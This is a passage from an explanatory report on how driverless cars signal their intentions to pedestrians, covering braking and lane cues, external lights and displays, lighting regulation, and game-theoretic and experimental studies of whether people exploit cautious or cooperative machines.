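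Lane position may be more useful for showing that a car won't stop. Fuest and colleagues (2018), whose work Sripada and colleagues discuss, asked human drivers to show through their driving that they would not yield to pedestrians. Most moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian, and pedestrians who had to wait preferred the car to pass farther away. Fuest and colleagues concluded that a car that isn't yielding should keep a constant speed and stay towards the centre of the road. In Sripada and colleagues' videos, moving away made little difference to whether people felt safe to cross in front of such a car, but it does give the pedestrian more room.

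Some drivers speed up to claim priority. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), simulated pedestrians were more likely to give way when a nearby vehicle kept accelerating. Speeding up is a poor method for a driverless car because it lengthens the braking distance just when someone may step out. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), which analysed recordings of human drivers, found that a few pedestrians crossed even though the vehicle was accelerating.

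Constant speed is safer, but pedestrians can't tell what it means until the car passes the point where it would normally start braking. If a company's cars always start braking for pedestrians 41 metres away when travelling at 40 km/h, a pedestrian who knows this can tell that a car 30 metres away and still doing 40 km/h is not going to stop. If the cars sometimes start braking only at 15 metres, the pedestrian has to wait until then to find out. Consistent early braking therefore also makes it easier to tell when a car isn't yielding.

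### When slowing down means something else

Cars also slow down for corners, speed bumps, queues and passengers who want to get out, and pedestrians may mistake any of these for yielding. A low speed can mislead them even when the car is not braking. Tian and colleagues stopped their simulation at various points and asked participants whether the car was stopping for them or passing. When a car was approaching at a constant 25 km/h, nearly 90% initially thought it was giving way when it was six seconds away, and 65% did when it was three seconds away.

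They rarely acted on this mistake when the gap was short. Hardly anyone crossed in front of a car that started three seconds away and kept its speed. On a real street, though, a pedestrian who believes a car is yielding may step out later, when the car is closer.

This complicates the advice to ease off when a pedestrian's intention is unclear. If the car slows from 40 to 30 km/h to see what she does, she may conclude that it is yielding and step out. That is acceptable as long as the software is ready to stop for her. At 30 km/h and 25 metres from its stopping point, the car needs to brake at only 1.4 m/s². It is dangerous for the car to slow as a precaution and then speed up as soon as the software predicts that she will wait, because by then she may have started to walk. If the car has slowed noticeably in front of someone at the kerb, it should speed up again only while it could still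 stop for her.

A turning car has to slow down whether or not it yields, so its braking is an ambiguous signal. Harkin notes in *Interaction at Intersections* that most of the evidence on braking as a signal comes from relatively simple manoeuvres. *What to rely on* (2023), a video experiment with turning automated vehicles, found that the vehicles' movement and distance were still the main influences on whether people crossed. Pedestrians therefore rely on cues that are less informative at a corner. A car could make its intention clearer by slowing below its normal turning speed before it starts to turn, because the corner alone would not explain the extra braking.

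### Stopping, waiting and starting again

A driverless car's movements may be hardest to interpret after it has stopped. *The Halting Problem* (2023), by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes an example from the study. A family of four was waiting to cross a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A car approached and slowed, and the two adults waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When the family began to cross, the car started moving and they jumped back onto the pavement. The person in the back seat rolled down the window and shouted an apology, explaining that the car was self-driving.

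The family had offered to let the car go first, so its stop was in effect a refusal. After 11 seconds, they reasonably assumed it was waiting for them to cross. Each of the car's movements might have been safe on its own, but together they signaled that the family could cross and then put them at risk.

Brown reports in The Conversation that, in the team's recordings, the cars most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes his later footage of four-way intersections in the United States, where the cars stop and take a long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they then start at the same moment as another car and stop again. A pedestrian and a car can also repeatedly wait, start at the same time and stop.

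These studies show how encounters go wrong but not how often, because enthusiasts chose what to film and upload and the researchers looked for moments of trouble. The 2023 footage also predates the software in today's robotaxis.

Hannah Pelikan, who has filmed self-driving shuttle buses for the same project, argues that stopping is not always the safe option, because a machine that shows uncertainty by stopping can create new problems. She says the vehicle should accelerate quickly when people make room for it. This would have worked for the family, who were standing on the kerb and waving, but it would be dangerous if the software mistook a pedestrian's pause in the middle of the lane for an offer to let the vehicle pass.

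A mistaken start is more dangerous when the car has less space in front of it. If the car has stopped 2.5 metres short of a pedestrian's path and pulls away at 1 m/s², it reaches that path in 2.2 seconds, before the pedestrian can cross the lane. From 8 metres it takes four seconds, which gives the pedestrian time to finish crossing even if the car never brakes. Creeping forward uses up this space. It also looks like the car is pulling away and can startle someone who is still crossing. The car should stay completely still while anyone is in front of it or stepping towards its path. Once it starts, it should keep going unless someone moves into its way.

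## Adding lights, text and sound

Pedestrians can miss early, gentle braking, and they cannot always tell why a driverless car has stopped. Designers hope to solve both problems with external signals, which are lights, displays or sounds on the outside of a vehicle that indicate its state or intention to other road users. Researchers call them external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs). Google filed the first known patent for one in 2013, and Tran and colleagues have since reviewed 620 publications on the subject. Of these, 424 involve pedestrians, but only ten focus on driverless vehicles in service or being tested on public roads.

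### Medium, colour, place and timing

Tran and colleagues counted how many publications studied each kind of signal. The table lists the six most common kinds and an important weakness of each.

| Medium | Publications | What the pedestrian sees or hears | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 163 | A strip, lamp or front brake light that glows or pulses | She has to learn what it means |
| Display | 153 | Words or symbols, often on the bumper or windscreen | She has to be close enough to read it |
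| Human-like features | 47 | Eyes that follow her, or a smile | An expression is a vague guide to what the car will do |
| Sound | 44 | Speech, a bell or a hum | Traffic noise can drown it |
| Projection | 37 | A stop line, arrow or zebra crossing on the road | Weather and lighting can make it hard to see |
| Wearable device | 27 | A message on her phone or watch | She has to own the device and carry it |

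Lights are cheap and visible from far away, but their meaning isn't obvious. In the virtual-reality experiment by Xu and colleagues, eight of the 32 participants said they could not understand what a light strip meant, and one wondered whether it was just decoration. Words are clearer but have to be large. A person with normal eyesight can just read a letter that covers about five minutes of arc. At 45 metres, roughly the distance at which a car travelling at 40 km/h should begin a gentle stop, that letter is 6.5 cm tall. Someone who sees half as well needs letters 13 cm tall.

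Words also exclude people who don't read the language. One participant pointed out that this includes some deaf people whose first language is a sign language. Symbols avoid this problem, but 14 of the 32 participants thought they could be unclear, especially the standing figure that the car displayed while it was slowing. When the car had both a light strip and a display, people tended to look at the strip while the car was far away and at the words or symbol as it came closer, which is a good reason to combine the two.

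Sounds are at least as ambiguous as lights. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues in which many people heard a bell as calm and inviting, while others took it as an urgent warning.

Many designers choose cyan or turquoise lights because ordinary vehicle lamps and traffic lights do not use either colour. Green is more familiar, but a green light on the front of a car could mean either that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going. Pedestrians already look at the front of a car for signs of braking, so a signal there is in their view, but a cyclist beside the car cannot see it. Some designers therefore run the light strip round all four sides.

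The best moment to switch on the signal depends on how the car brakes. If it comes on when braking begins, a pedestrian has about seven seconds to notice it when the car stops early from 40 km/h, and less than three when it stops late. A designer could switch it on earlier, but the car would then signal a stop while still moving at full speed. A car that signals 41 metres from its stopping line and starts braking at 15 metres stays at full speed for 2.3 seconds after signalling. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that such inconsistencies can confuse or distract pedestrians and make them trust the car less.

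### Saying what the car is doing or telling people what to do

A display can show "Braking", which describes the vehicle, or "Walk", which instructs the pedestrian. Researchers call the first kind of message allocentric and the second egocentric.

Pedestrians often prefer signs that give instructions over signs that describe what the car is doing, and they can be quicker to act on instructions. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two in virtual reality with 45 people who had to cross in front of two lanes of automated cars. When only the cars in the nearer lane had signs, participants waited an average of 7.6 seconds before crossing with instructions and 8.9 seconds with descriptions. Without any signs, they waited 11.7 seconds. They also rated the instructions as more useful and more satisfying. This is unsurprising, since someone who reads "Braking"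 still has to work out that the car is braking for her and that she can go.

Even so, Tran and colleagues find broad agreement among the reviews in their collection that a car's messages should describe the car rather than instruct pedestrians. One reason is that everybody nearby can see the sign. If a car has stopped for a woman on its right, "Walk" may be good advice for her but could lead a child on its left to step in front of a bus. "Stopped" is true for both of them. A car also has much better information about its own brakes than about everything else that might hit a pedestrian. "Stopped" is still accurate if a motorcyclist overtakes the car.

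Displays that describe what the car is doing may not have to make pedestrians slower to cross than displays that tell them to walk. Xu and colleagues tested two displays with the same light strip. One added the words "SLOWING" and "STOPPED", and the other added a standing figure that changed to a walking one, much like a pedestrian traffic light. The walking figure is close to an instruction, but people stepped into the road after 6.1 seconds with the figures and 6.0 seconds with the words.

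A factual message such as "Stopped" can still be incomplete, because a car that is about to pull away is also stopped. A slow walker can't tell from the message whether she has time to cross. The display therefore has to change well before the car moves, and the car has to stay still until anyone who started crossing before the change is out of its path.

### Whether a driverless car needs a signal at all

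Researchers still disagree about whether external signals are necessary. De Winter and Dodou set out the arguments on both sides in a 2022 review, which Tran and colleagues summarise.

The critics argue that pedestrians already decide when to cross by watching how a vehicle moves, whether or not they can see a driver, so a signal may be unnecessary. A display also draws pedestrians' attention away from the car's movement and other traffic, and they may come to rely on it too much. If each manufacturer chooses its own colour, wording and rhythm, pedestrians may also have to learn a different code for each make of driverless car.

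Supporters reply that motion can mislead, as it did when people in the Leeds simulator mistook a slow but steady approach for yielding. If yielding cars always displayed a signal, pedestrians would know that a car without one was not yielding. A lamp is also visible from much farther away than a driver's eyes, even at night. It can replace some of the acknowledgement that people get from a driver's glance and show whether the car is driving itself.

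Supporters also point out that people want signals. On a scale of one to seven, Xu and colleagues' hearing participants rated the need for visual signals at 5.9, and their deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rated it at 6.4. But both groups had just finished an experiment about signals, which probably made signals seem more important.

The critics' case is convincing for ordinary encounters, where the car brakes early and the pedestrian is watching. Signals are more useful when the car's motion is hard to interpret, for example when it has already stopped, is turning a corner or is starting to slow down far away. Tran and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should ask when a signal is needed, for whom and in what form, instead of whether cars need signals in general.

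They compare the debate to an older one about pedestrian crossings that make a sound for blind people. When these appeared in the middle of the twentieth century, many people thought visual signals were enough, and even the main organisations of blind people in the United States disagreed about the new crossings. People later debated which junctions needed the sounds and what kind to use. Brake lights and indicators also began as optional additions to drivers' hand signals.

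### Experiments with real cars

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, tested a light band on a real car. They told pedestrians that the car was automated, although a person was driving it. The car yielded early or late at low speed, with the band off, glowing steadily to signal that the car was driving itself, or changing to signal that it was also yielding.

Pedestrians started crossing earlier when the light band showed that the car was yielding than when it was off or glowing steadily. They also felt safer and trusted the car more. They rated the yielding signal even higher when the car braked early. The steady light correctly showed that the car was driving itself, but not whether it would stop.

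The result fits the experiment on the Spanish campus, where a green light led people to cross earlier only if the car also braked early. One plausible explanation is that a car that brakes early spends several seconds slowing as it approaches, and a signal can be useful throughout that time. When the car brakes late, it has nearly stopped before most people have time to read the signal and act on it.

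Lau and colleagues explain that earlier experiments with real cars gave mixed results. Loew and colleagues (2022) found that pedestrians started crossing significantly earlier when a light band pulsed to show that the car was yielding. Faas and colleagues (2020) used a car that approached at 30 km/h, began to yield 25 metres away and stopped 7 metres short. People felt safer with a signal. On average they set off earliest when it showed that the car was yielding, but the differences in timing were not statistically significant.

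Faas and colleagues also tried a light that followed pedestrians as they crossed, as a substitute for eye contact. People took longer to cross with it, and interviews suggested that the light drew too much of their attention. A designer who wants to reassure a pedestrian that the car has detected her should therefore have the car signal this before she steps out, and not while she is crossing.

In another experiment with a real car, Dey and colleagues (2020) combined a light band with three ways of braking. People were more willing to cross when the yielding signal came with early or gentle braking than with late, hard braking. The participants only reported their willingness and never crossed the road.

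### Learning what a signal means

Experiments may disagree partly because their participants knew different amounts about the signals. In a BMW simulator study by Dietrich and colleagues (2020), the type of signal did not affect when people started crossing, but people crossed earlier after the researchers explained what the signals meant.

People can also learn what a signal means without an explanation. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment by Avsar and colleagues (2021) in which participants understood a light band correctly after at most three encounters. Someone who lives where robotaxis are common could see the signal that often in a single walk. But a tourist, or a child new to walking to school alone, may first see it when a car is already approaching. A signal that requires learning should therefore be safe to ignore, so the car must brake as clearly as it would without one.

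Only 13 of the publications that Tran and colleagues classify deal with familiarity, novelty or repeated exposure. The usual experiment lasts about an hour and shows people the same signal many times, so it can measure how quickly they learn the signal but not whether they still pay attention to it after a year.

### Better ratings, small savings in time

Virtual reality lets researchers test more signals and situations. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put 40 people aged 21 to 30 into each of three roles, as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. Automated cars yielded to them, with or without a slowly pulsing cyan strip round all four sides. Nobody told them what the strip meant. Each person went through 18 scenes, some of which included bystanders or other traffic that got in the way.

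| Rating | Without the strip | With the strip |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to +3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| How understandable the car was (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental effort (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |

These are large improvements. The difference in feelings of safety is about three quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The effects on behaviour were smaller and mixed. With the strip, drivers entered a junction 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer to reach theirs. The time at which pedestrians stepped out did not change significantly.

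The pedestrian result may partly reflect the design of the scene. The first car to yield came only after 18 seconds, but participants stepped into the road after an average of 13 to 18 seconds, depending on the distractions. Many probably crossed through a gap before that car arrived, so the strip could not have influenced them. The cyclists had the right of way and were riding straight while cars turned across their path. They may have slowed to work out what the light meant, and in two of the three kinds of scene they looked at the cars more when the strip was on.

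Xu and colleagues measured how long pedestrians took to step into the road after a car began to slow. Their 32 participants walked on a treadmill-like platform and crossed 512 times in all.

| Visual signal | Time until stepping out | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 s | 3.30 |
| Light strip | 6.4 s | 3.78 |
| Light strip and words | 6.0 s | 4.30 |
| Light strip and figures | 6.1 s | 4.25 |

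The signals saved between 0.7 and 1.1 seconds. The differences between the three kinds of visual signal were too small to show which was fastest, but people clearly trusted the car more when words or figures accompanied the strip. With these additions, they also looked at the car for about a second less, which suggests that they learned what they needed from the display sooner. Participants stepped out before the car had stopped about equally often with each signal, and nobody was hit.

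Xu and colleagues also tested spoken messages announcing that the car was slowing and then that it had stopped. Speech raised ratings of trust and safety but did not make people cross sooner. Only nine of the 16 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said they could hear it, and none of the four who used British Sign Language could make out the words. The hearing participants had no trouble with it, but they were in a quiet laboratory. Eight participants doubted that it would work in real traffic.

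Blind pedestrians need a signal they can hear. Xu and colleagues describe earlier work in which people with little or no sight preferred speech to other sounds. A car that has to communicate with everyone therefore needs both visual and audible signals. Speech would annoy the neighbours if every car at a busy crossing used it. To limit the noise, a car could speak only when it has stopped for someone who may not be able to see it.

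### Signalling only when it helps

A car that signals at every crossing will often signal to people who have already decided whether to cross. Sun and colleagues designed a system that first estimates what the pedestrian and the car are each likely to do, then determines whether a signal would help.

To judge a pedestrian's intention, the software calculates the acceleration that would bring her to the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car. If the car will get there in *T* seconds, and she is *d* metres away from the point and walking at speed *v*, that acceleration is

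*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*)/*T*²

Suppose the car is four seconds away and the woman is three metres from the point. If she is walking at 1.3 m/s, *a* is −0.28 m/s². She would have to slow down to arrive at the same time as the car, so she is on course to go first. If she is standing still, *a* is +0.38 m/s². She would have to speed up, so she seems to be letting the car pass.

Sun and colleagues set the dividing line using 275 close encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, filmed by drones at junctions without traffic lights. With their values, the line for a car four seconds away is about −0.1 m/s². The software makes the same calculation from the pedestrian's side to estimate what the car appears to be doing. It can then detect whether the car and pedestrian agree about who goes first or both seem to be yielding, in which case each may wait for the other.

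The method classified 95% to 96% of the recorded moments correctly. That is impressive, but moments from the same encounter resemble each other, and the selected encounters were all close ones in which people were already reacting to each other. The method also doesn't distinguish a pedestrian who is waiting to see whether the car will stop from one who is reading her phone. If the car is yielding, it makes sense to signal to both, and the pedestrian reading her phone loses nothing by ignoring the signal.

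In virtual reality, people crossed more efficiently with this system than with a signal that came on at a fixed distance. It distracted their gaze less and did not make crossing less safe. The approach is promising because it limits the main drawback of signals, which is the attention they take. But it also makes the signals less predictable. A pedestrian who sees one yielding car light up and the next stay dark may conclude that the second will not stop.

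### When people trust a wrong signal

People who cross sooner because of a signal may also do so when the signal is wrong. The software may turn the signal on for a pedestrian and then change the car's planned movement, or the signal may be correct but meant for someone else. Ye and colleagues cite studies, including one by Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022), suggesting that instructions can prompt people to step out before it is safe.

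Even a reliable signal would sometimes fail in a large fleet. If each of Waymo's roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California included one signal to a pedestrian, and one signal in 100,000 was wrong, there would be three or four wrong signals every week. A pedestrian who has seen hundreds of correct signals has little reason to check the car's speed before crossing. People learn the signals quickly, which makes the signals useful but also means that people soon trust them in this way.

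Designers can reduce the danger by making the signal more likely to stay off by mistake than to come on by mistake. If it fails to come on, a pedestrian waits a little longer and judges the car by its motion, but if it comes on wrongly, she may walk in front of a moving car. The software should therefore turn the signal on only when the car is already braking hard enough to stop, and the car should then complete the stop even if the pedestrian seems to have changed her mind. A front brake light comes close to this, since it shows only that the car is braking. But it would also come on before corners and speed bumps, so a pedestrian could not tell from it whether the car was stopping for her.

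Researchers have paid little attention to failures. Tran and colleagues found only 14 publications on malfunctions, misleading signals and excessive trust. *eHMI for All* included only scenes in which the car yielded, so its high trust ratings show that people believed accurate signals, but not whether they would notice a false one.

### Several pedestrians and several cars

Most experiments involve one pedestrian and one car. Tran and colleagues count 43 publications on situations with more pedestrians or more cars. When several people are waiting, a light on the bumper does not show which of them the car is stopping for. If the car stops for a man at the near corner, a woman 15 metres farther along may think the light is for her and start to cross just as the car pulls away. A stop line projected on the road would show where the car will stop, but only if people can see the line. Xu and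 colleagues describe one comparison in which participants preferred projection when there were several pedestrians.

Ye and colleagues tested the contradictory messages that several cars can produce. Their participants, aged 20 to 28, faced two lanes of traffic, with the cars in each lane travelling at 14.4 km/h and four seconds apart. The cars in each lane had no signs, signs that described the car ("Braking" or "Driving") or signs that gave instructions ("Walk" or "Stop"). In each scene the cars in one lane yielded and those in the other did not.

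The table shows how long pedestrians waited and their margin in the nearer lane, which is the time between a pedestrian leaving a car's path and the car reaching it. The ranges cover the different kinds of sign.

| Which cars had signs | Average wait | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 s | 2.6 s |
| Nearer lane only | 7.6–8.9 s | 1.7–1.8 s |
| Farther lane only | 9.1–9.5 s | 2.0 s |
| Both lanes | 13.4–15.0 s | 1.2–1.9 s |

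Signs in one lane made people cross sooner but with less time to spare. With signs in both lanes, people waited longer than without signs and still had less time to spare. When only the farther lane had signs, cars in that lane got 27% to 34% of the time people spent looking at cars before crossing, compared with 17% without signs, even though people had to cross the nearer lane first.

Ye and colleagues also estimated how many people the signs misled. They counted a participant as misled if a sign in one lane invited her to cross and she then spent unusually little time watching and waiting for the cars in the other lane, compared with scenes without the inviting sign. When the farther cars displayed a sign and yielded while the nearer cars kept going without one, "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 participants and "Braking" misled five.

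This supports the advice against giving instructions, but in other combinations, where the nearer cars yielded and the farther ones drove on with signs of their own, "Walk" misled only two people, while "Braking" misled 13 or 14. Each participant saw each combination once, and short glances are only an indirect measure of whether someone has been misled. The experiment is therefore better evidence that conflicting signs are a problem than that one kind of wording is always safer.

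Experience did not protect the participants, 35 of whom were transport researchers or practitioners. Those who said they trusted the signals more had more close calls in the nearer lane, although those who understood them better had fewer. Public information about driverless cars should therefore explain the limits of the signals, especially that a yielding signal applies to only one car and another may be approaching in the next lane.

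### What manufacturers have put on the road

Car makers have shown far more signals than they have deployed. Tran and colleagues identified 29 concepts for passenger cars. In these, an Audi laser spelled "Stop!" to pedestrians, a Mercedes-Benz projected a zebra crossing on the road, and a Jaguar had large eyes that appeared to look at people. Most signals that have reached public roads are simple lights, displays and sounds.

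In 2020, Waymo put LED domes on the roofs of its cars to show identifiers that helped riders find the right car. By 2023, the domes could also show yellow and green symbols warning that a pedestrian was crossing or that someone was getting in or out, and could alert cyclists that a door was about to open. The cars also play a melody to help riders with poor sight find them, and make announcements to emergency crews.

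A warning that a pedestrian is crossing may be most useful to the driver behind, who often cannot see why the robotaxi has stopped. The display reassures the pedestrian no more than the car's movement does. A yielding signal did not reassure the father in Noe Valley whose daughter had fallen in front of a Waymo.

Mercedes-Benz has received approval for turquoise lamps that show when a car is driving itself. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses coloured lights and ordinary indicators. The driverless-shuttle maker Navya and the start-up Drive.ai experimented with words and symbols on their vehicles.

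In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and Pony.ai rely mainly on how their cars move, and WeRide uses an ordinary horn, following local habits. Tran and colleagues caution that they may have missed some external signals there, because public information about Chinese deployments is sparse and their review covers only English-language publications.

### What lighting rules allow

Regulations restrict the lights that companies can put on a car. In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 limits the colour, flashing pattern, position and brightness of exterior lamps, and Canada has an equivalent standard. A pulsing cyan strip that works well in a laboratory could break any of these limits. Where it applies, a United Nations regulation on vehicle lighting allows cars to project only white symbols on the road, which rules out a red stop line or a green arrow.

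The few rules written for automated vehicles mostly concern lamps that show whether the automated system is driving. In a review published in April 2026, Tran and colleagues found such a rule in force only in Singapore, which requires driverless vehicles on trial there to have distinctive lighting that shows when they are in automated mode. China had drafted a national standard for similar lamps but had not adopted it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, had published a recommended practice for them in 2019, and the International Organization for Standardization had issued guidance on visual signals in 2018 and 2025. Neither organization's documents are legally binding.

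Tran and colleagues recommend that regulators fix a few basics, such as permitted colours, brightness and flashing patterns, and let manufacturers vary the rest. Regulators already treat indicators this way. They tightly control the colour and flashing rate, but manufacturers can use a single bulb or a strip that lights up from one end to the other.

A common standard would spare pedestrians from learning a different code for each manufacturer. But regulators have started with lights that show only that a car is automated. That message helped least in Lau and colleagues' experiment, where people crossed earlier when the light showed that the car was yielding. Such a light could still help police and other drivers, but it would also make cautious cars easier to recognise for anyone who wants to step out in front of one.

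## Whether pedestrians take advantage of cautious vehicles

If a car is certain to stop, a pedestrian has little reason to wait for it. Adam Millard-Ball, then an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, analyzed how this could affect cities in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). An earlier summary of his argument, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), describes a hypothetical 2050 in which Manhattan is gridlocked, pedestrians cross wherever they like, and children play basketball on residential streets. Millard-Ball expects driverless cars to be so slow in dense districts that some people will walk or cycle instead.

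### Crossing the road as a game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing are in a similar position. Each does better if the other gives way, but the worst result for both is that neither does.

Suppose that a pedestrian loses time *w* by waiting, a crash is as bad for her as a delay of *C*, and the car yields with probability *p* if she steps out. The table gives her losses when *w* is five seconds and *C* is 100 seconds. The value of *C* comes from *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), which expresses the harm of a collision in seconds of delay to compare it with waiting.

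| | The car yields | The car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| She steps out | 0 s | 100 s |
| She waits | 5 s | 5 s |

If she steps out, her average loss is (1 − *p*)*C*. Stepping out is the better choice when this is less than *w*, so with these values *p* has to be above 95%.

With a human driver, the game has two stable outcomes: the pedestrian waits and the driver goes, or the driver stops and the pedestrian walks. Each is stable because both people are responding to what they expect the other to do. Millard-Ball argues that on most streets today pedestrians give way even when they have the right of way, because they have more to lose and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or distracted. If a car always yields (*p* = 100%), the only stable outcome is that the pedestrian walks.

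However, 100 seconds is far too low a value for a real collision, and Soni and Fox suggest that people would value one at something like millions of seconds. If *C* is a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, *p* has to be above 99.9995%, which allows one failure in 200,000. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers with room to stop fail to do so once in 10,000 times, and driverless cars once in a million. Her expected loss from stepping out is then 100 seconds in front of a human driver and one second in front of a driverless car. She should still wait for the human driver, and should step out in front of the driverless car only if she believes it is that reliable. She can't establish this by watching the cars, because someone who has seen 500 robotaxis stop without a failure can be reasonably sure only that they fail less than about six times in 1,000.

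Whether pedestrians can take advantage of a cautious car depends on how likely it is to stop for someone who is already walking into its path. This can be much more likely than stopping for someone who is waiting. Waymo's cars drove past Fowler most of the time when he took one step and stood still, but he could make one stop by darting out. At 40 km/h, however, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard needs about 16 metres to stop, so even a cautious one can't stop in time for someone who steps out closer than that.

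*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) presents a more detailed game between a vehicle and a cyclist at a zebra crossing. The cyclist can ride across, dismount and walk, or yield, and does not know in advance whether the next vehicle will have a driver. In the game's solution, driverless cars always stop and cyclists ride out in front of them, while cyclists facing a human driver usually yield. When Michieli and Badia simulated the game a million times, collisions became rarer as the share of driverless cars rose, so people could become bolder and still be safer. Much of this result follows from their choice of payoffs, which made stopping the driverless car's best move whatever the cyclist did.

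The prediction also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball recognised people might keep waiting while human-driven and driverless cars shared the road and looked alike. Suppose human drivers stop for 90% of people who step out and driverless cars stop for all of them. If a pedestrian can't tell them apart, *p* reaches 95% only when half the cars are driverless. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people in laboratory games who didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI also treated it like a human.

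Looking like an ordinary car could protect a driverless car from pedestrians who would take advantage of its caution, but today's robotaxis are recognisable. In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless cars operate, and 50 of them said the sensors helped make the cars recognisable.

### How a car that always yields gets stuck

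A machine that always gives way in a crowd may never get to move. This is called the freezing robot problem, and it can happen even if nobody is trying to take advantage of the machine.

A stopped car might need *T* = 8 seconds between one pedestrian stepping out and the next, so that the first can get clear and the car can pull away and pass. If people step out at random, *m* seconds apart on average, the chance that any one gap lasts at least *T* seconds is e^(−*T*/*m*). On average, the car waits *m*(e^(*T*/*m*) − 1) − *T* seconds for a long enough gap.

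| Average time between pedestrians | Chance that the next gap is long enough | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 45% | 4 s |
| 4 s | 14% | 18 s |
| 2 s | 2% | 99 s |

With five times as many pedestrians, the car waits more than 20 times as long. Real pedestrians often arrive in groups, for example when a traffic light up the street changes, which leaves longer gaps than the formula assumes. Even so, a car that never goes first would wait a long time outside a railway station at rush hour.

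Cars wait longer when fewer pedestrians let them go first, just as they do when there are more pedestrians. Suppose pedestrians arrive four seconds apart on average, and half of them let a waiting car go first. Those who insist on crossing are then eight seconds apart on average, and the car waits a little under six seconds. If everyone insists, it waits about 18 seconds. Pedestrians can cause this increase without becoming reckless, simply by no longer letting cars go first.

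### Cooperating with machines for money

Economic games can test whether people do fewer favours for machines than for people. For *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues ran nine experiments. Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021). Participants were recruited online and played for points worth two US cents each. The researchers told them whether their partner was an anonymous person or an AI, which imitated human players' choices.

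People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to cooperate and are more willing to take advantage of it. The Trust game helps separate these explanations because only one of its two players has a chance to exploit the other. The first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second. The second can share, for 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

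| Game and decision | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |

Participants trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person, but when the AI made the trusting move, two thirds kept the money. Participants expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from people in the Trust, Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt games, so a general distrust of machines can't explain the results.

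A wish to beat the machine also cannot explain why people take advantage of it. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than they would have scored by cooperating. People cooperated with the AI nearly as often as with a person in that game, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game so that the second player had nothing to gain by being kind to the first. When an AI partner made the kind choice anyway, 78% of the people who then made the final decision took everything, compared with 57% when the partner was a person. People also felt significantly less guilty about taking everything from an AI. The researchers suggest that guilt and angry looks help keep drivers considerate, but a driverless car can't give angry looks.

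In the replications, the effect appeared again in the Trust game, even when the AI earned money for an institution. It was weaker in Chicken, the game most like a crossing, where more people cooperated than before. Karpus and colleagues think people may have been more averse to risk because the replications took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

*Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from Universitat Jaume I in Spain, reports a later laboratory experiment that found a narrower effect. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When participants played once, it made no difference whether their partner was a person or an artificial agent. When they played a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated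 less with the agent and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate, even though the agent was acting on behalf of a human.

The two studies' results for single games therefore conflict. The repeated games may be the better guide to how pedestrians will treat robotaxis, because a commuter can encounter the same company's software every morning even if she never meets the same driver twice. Culture may also matter, since *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* found that people exploit machines more than humans in some cultures but not in others.

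### How far these games resemble a street

LMU Munich goes further than the experiments support when it suggests in its announcement that drivers who let other people go first would refuse to do the same for a driverless car. In the game of Chicken, 56% of people cooperated with the AI, and the game didn't involve any actual driving.

The stakes in Karpus and colleagues' Chicken game were also much lower than in traffic, since a "crash" between two players cost each of them at most $1.40. Players received 70 points each if both cooperated and nothing if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player received 20 points and the other 100. Someone who thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *p* can expect 100*p* points from defecting and 20 + 50*p* from cooperating, so defecting is the better choice once *p* is above 40%. Stepping in front of a car is the better choice only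 if the car is more than 95% likely to yield, even when the harm from a crash is set unrealistically low.

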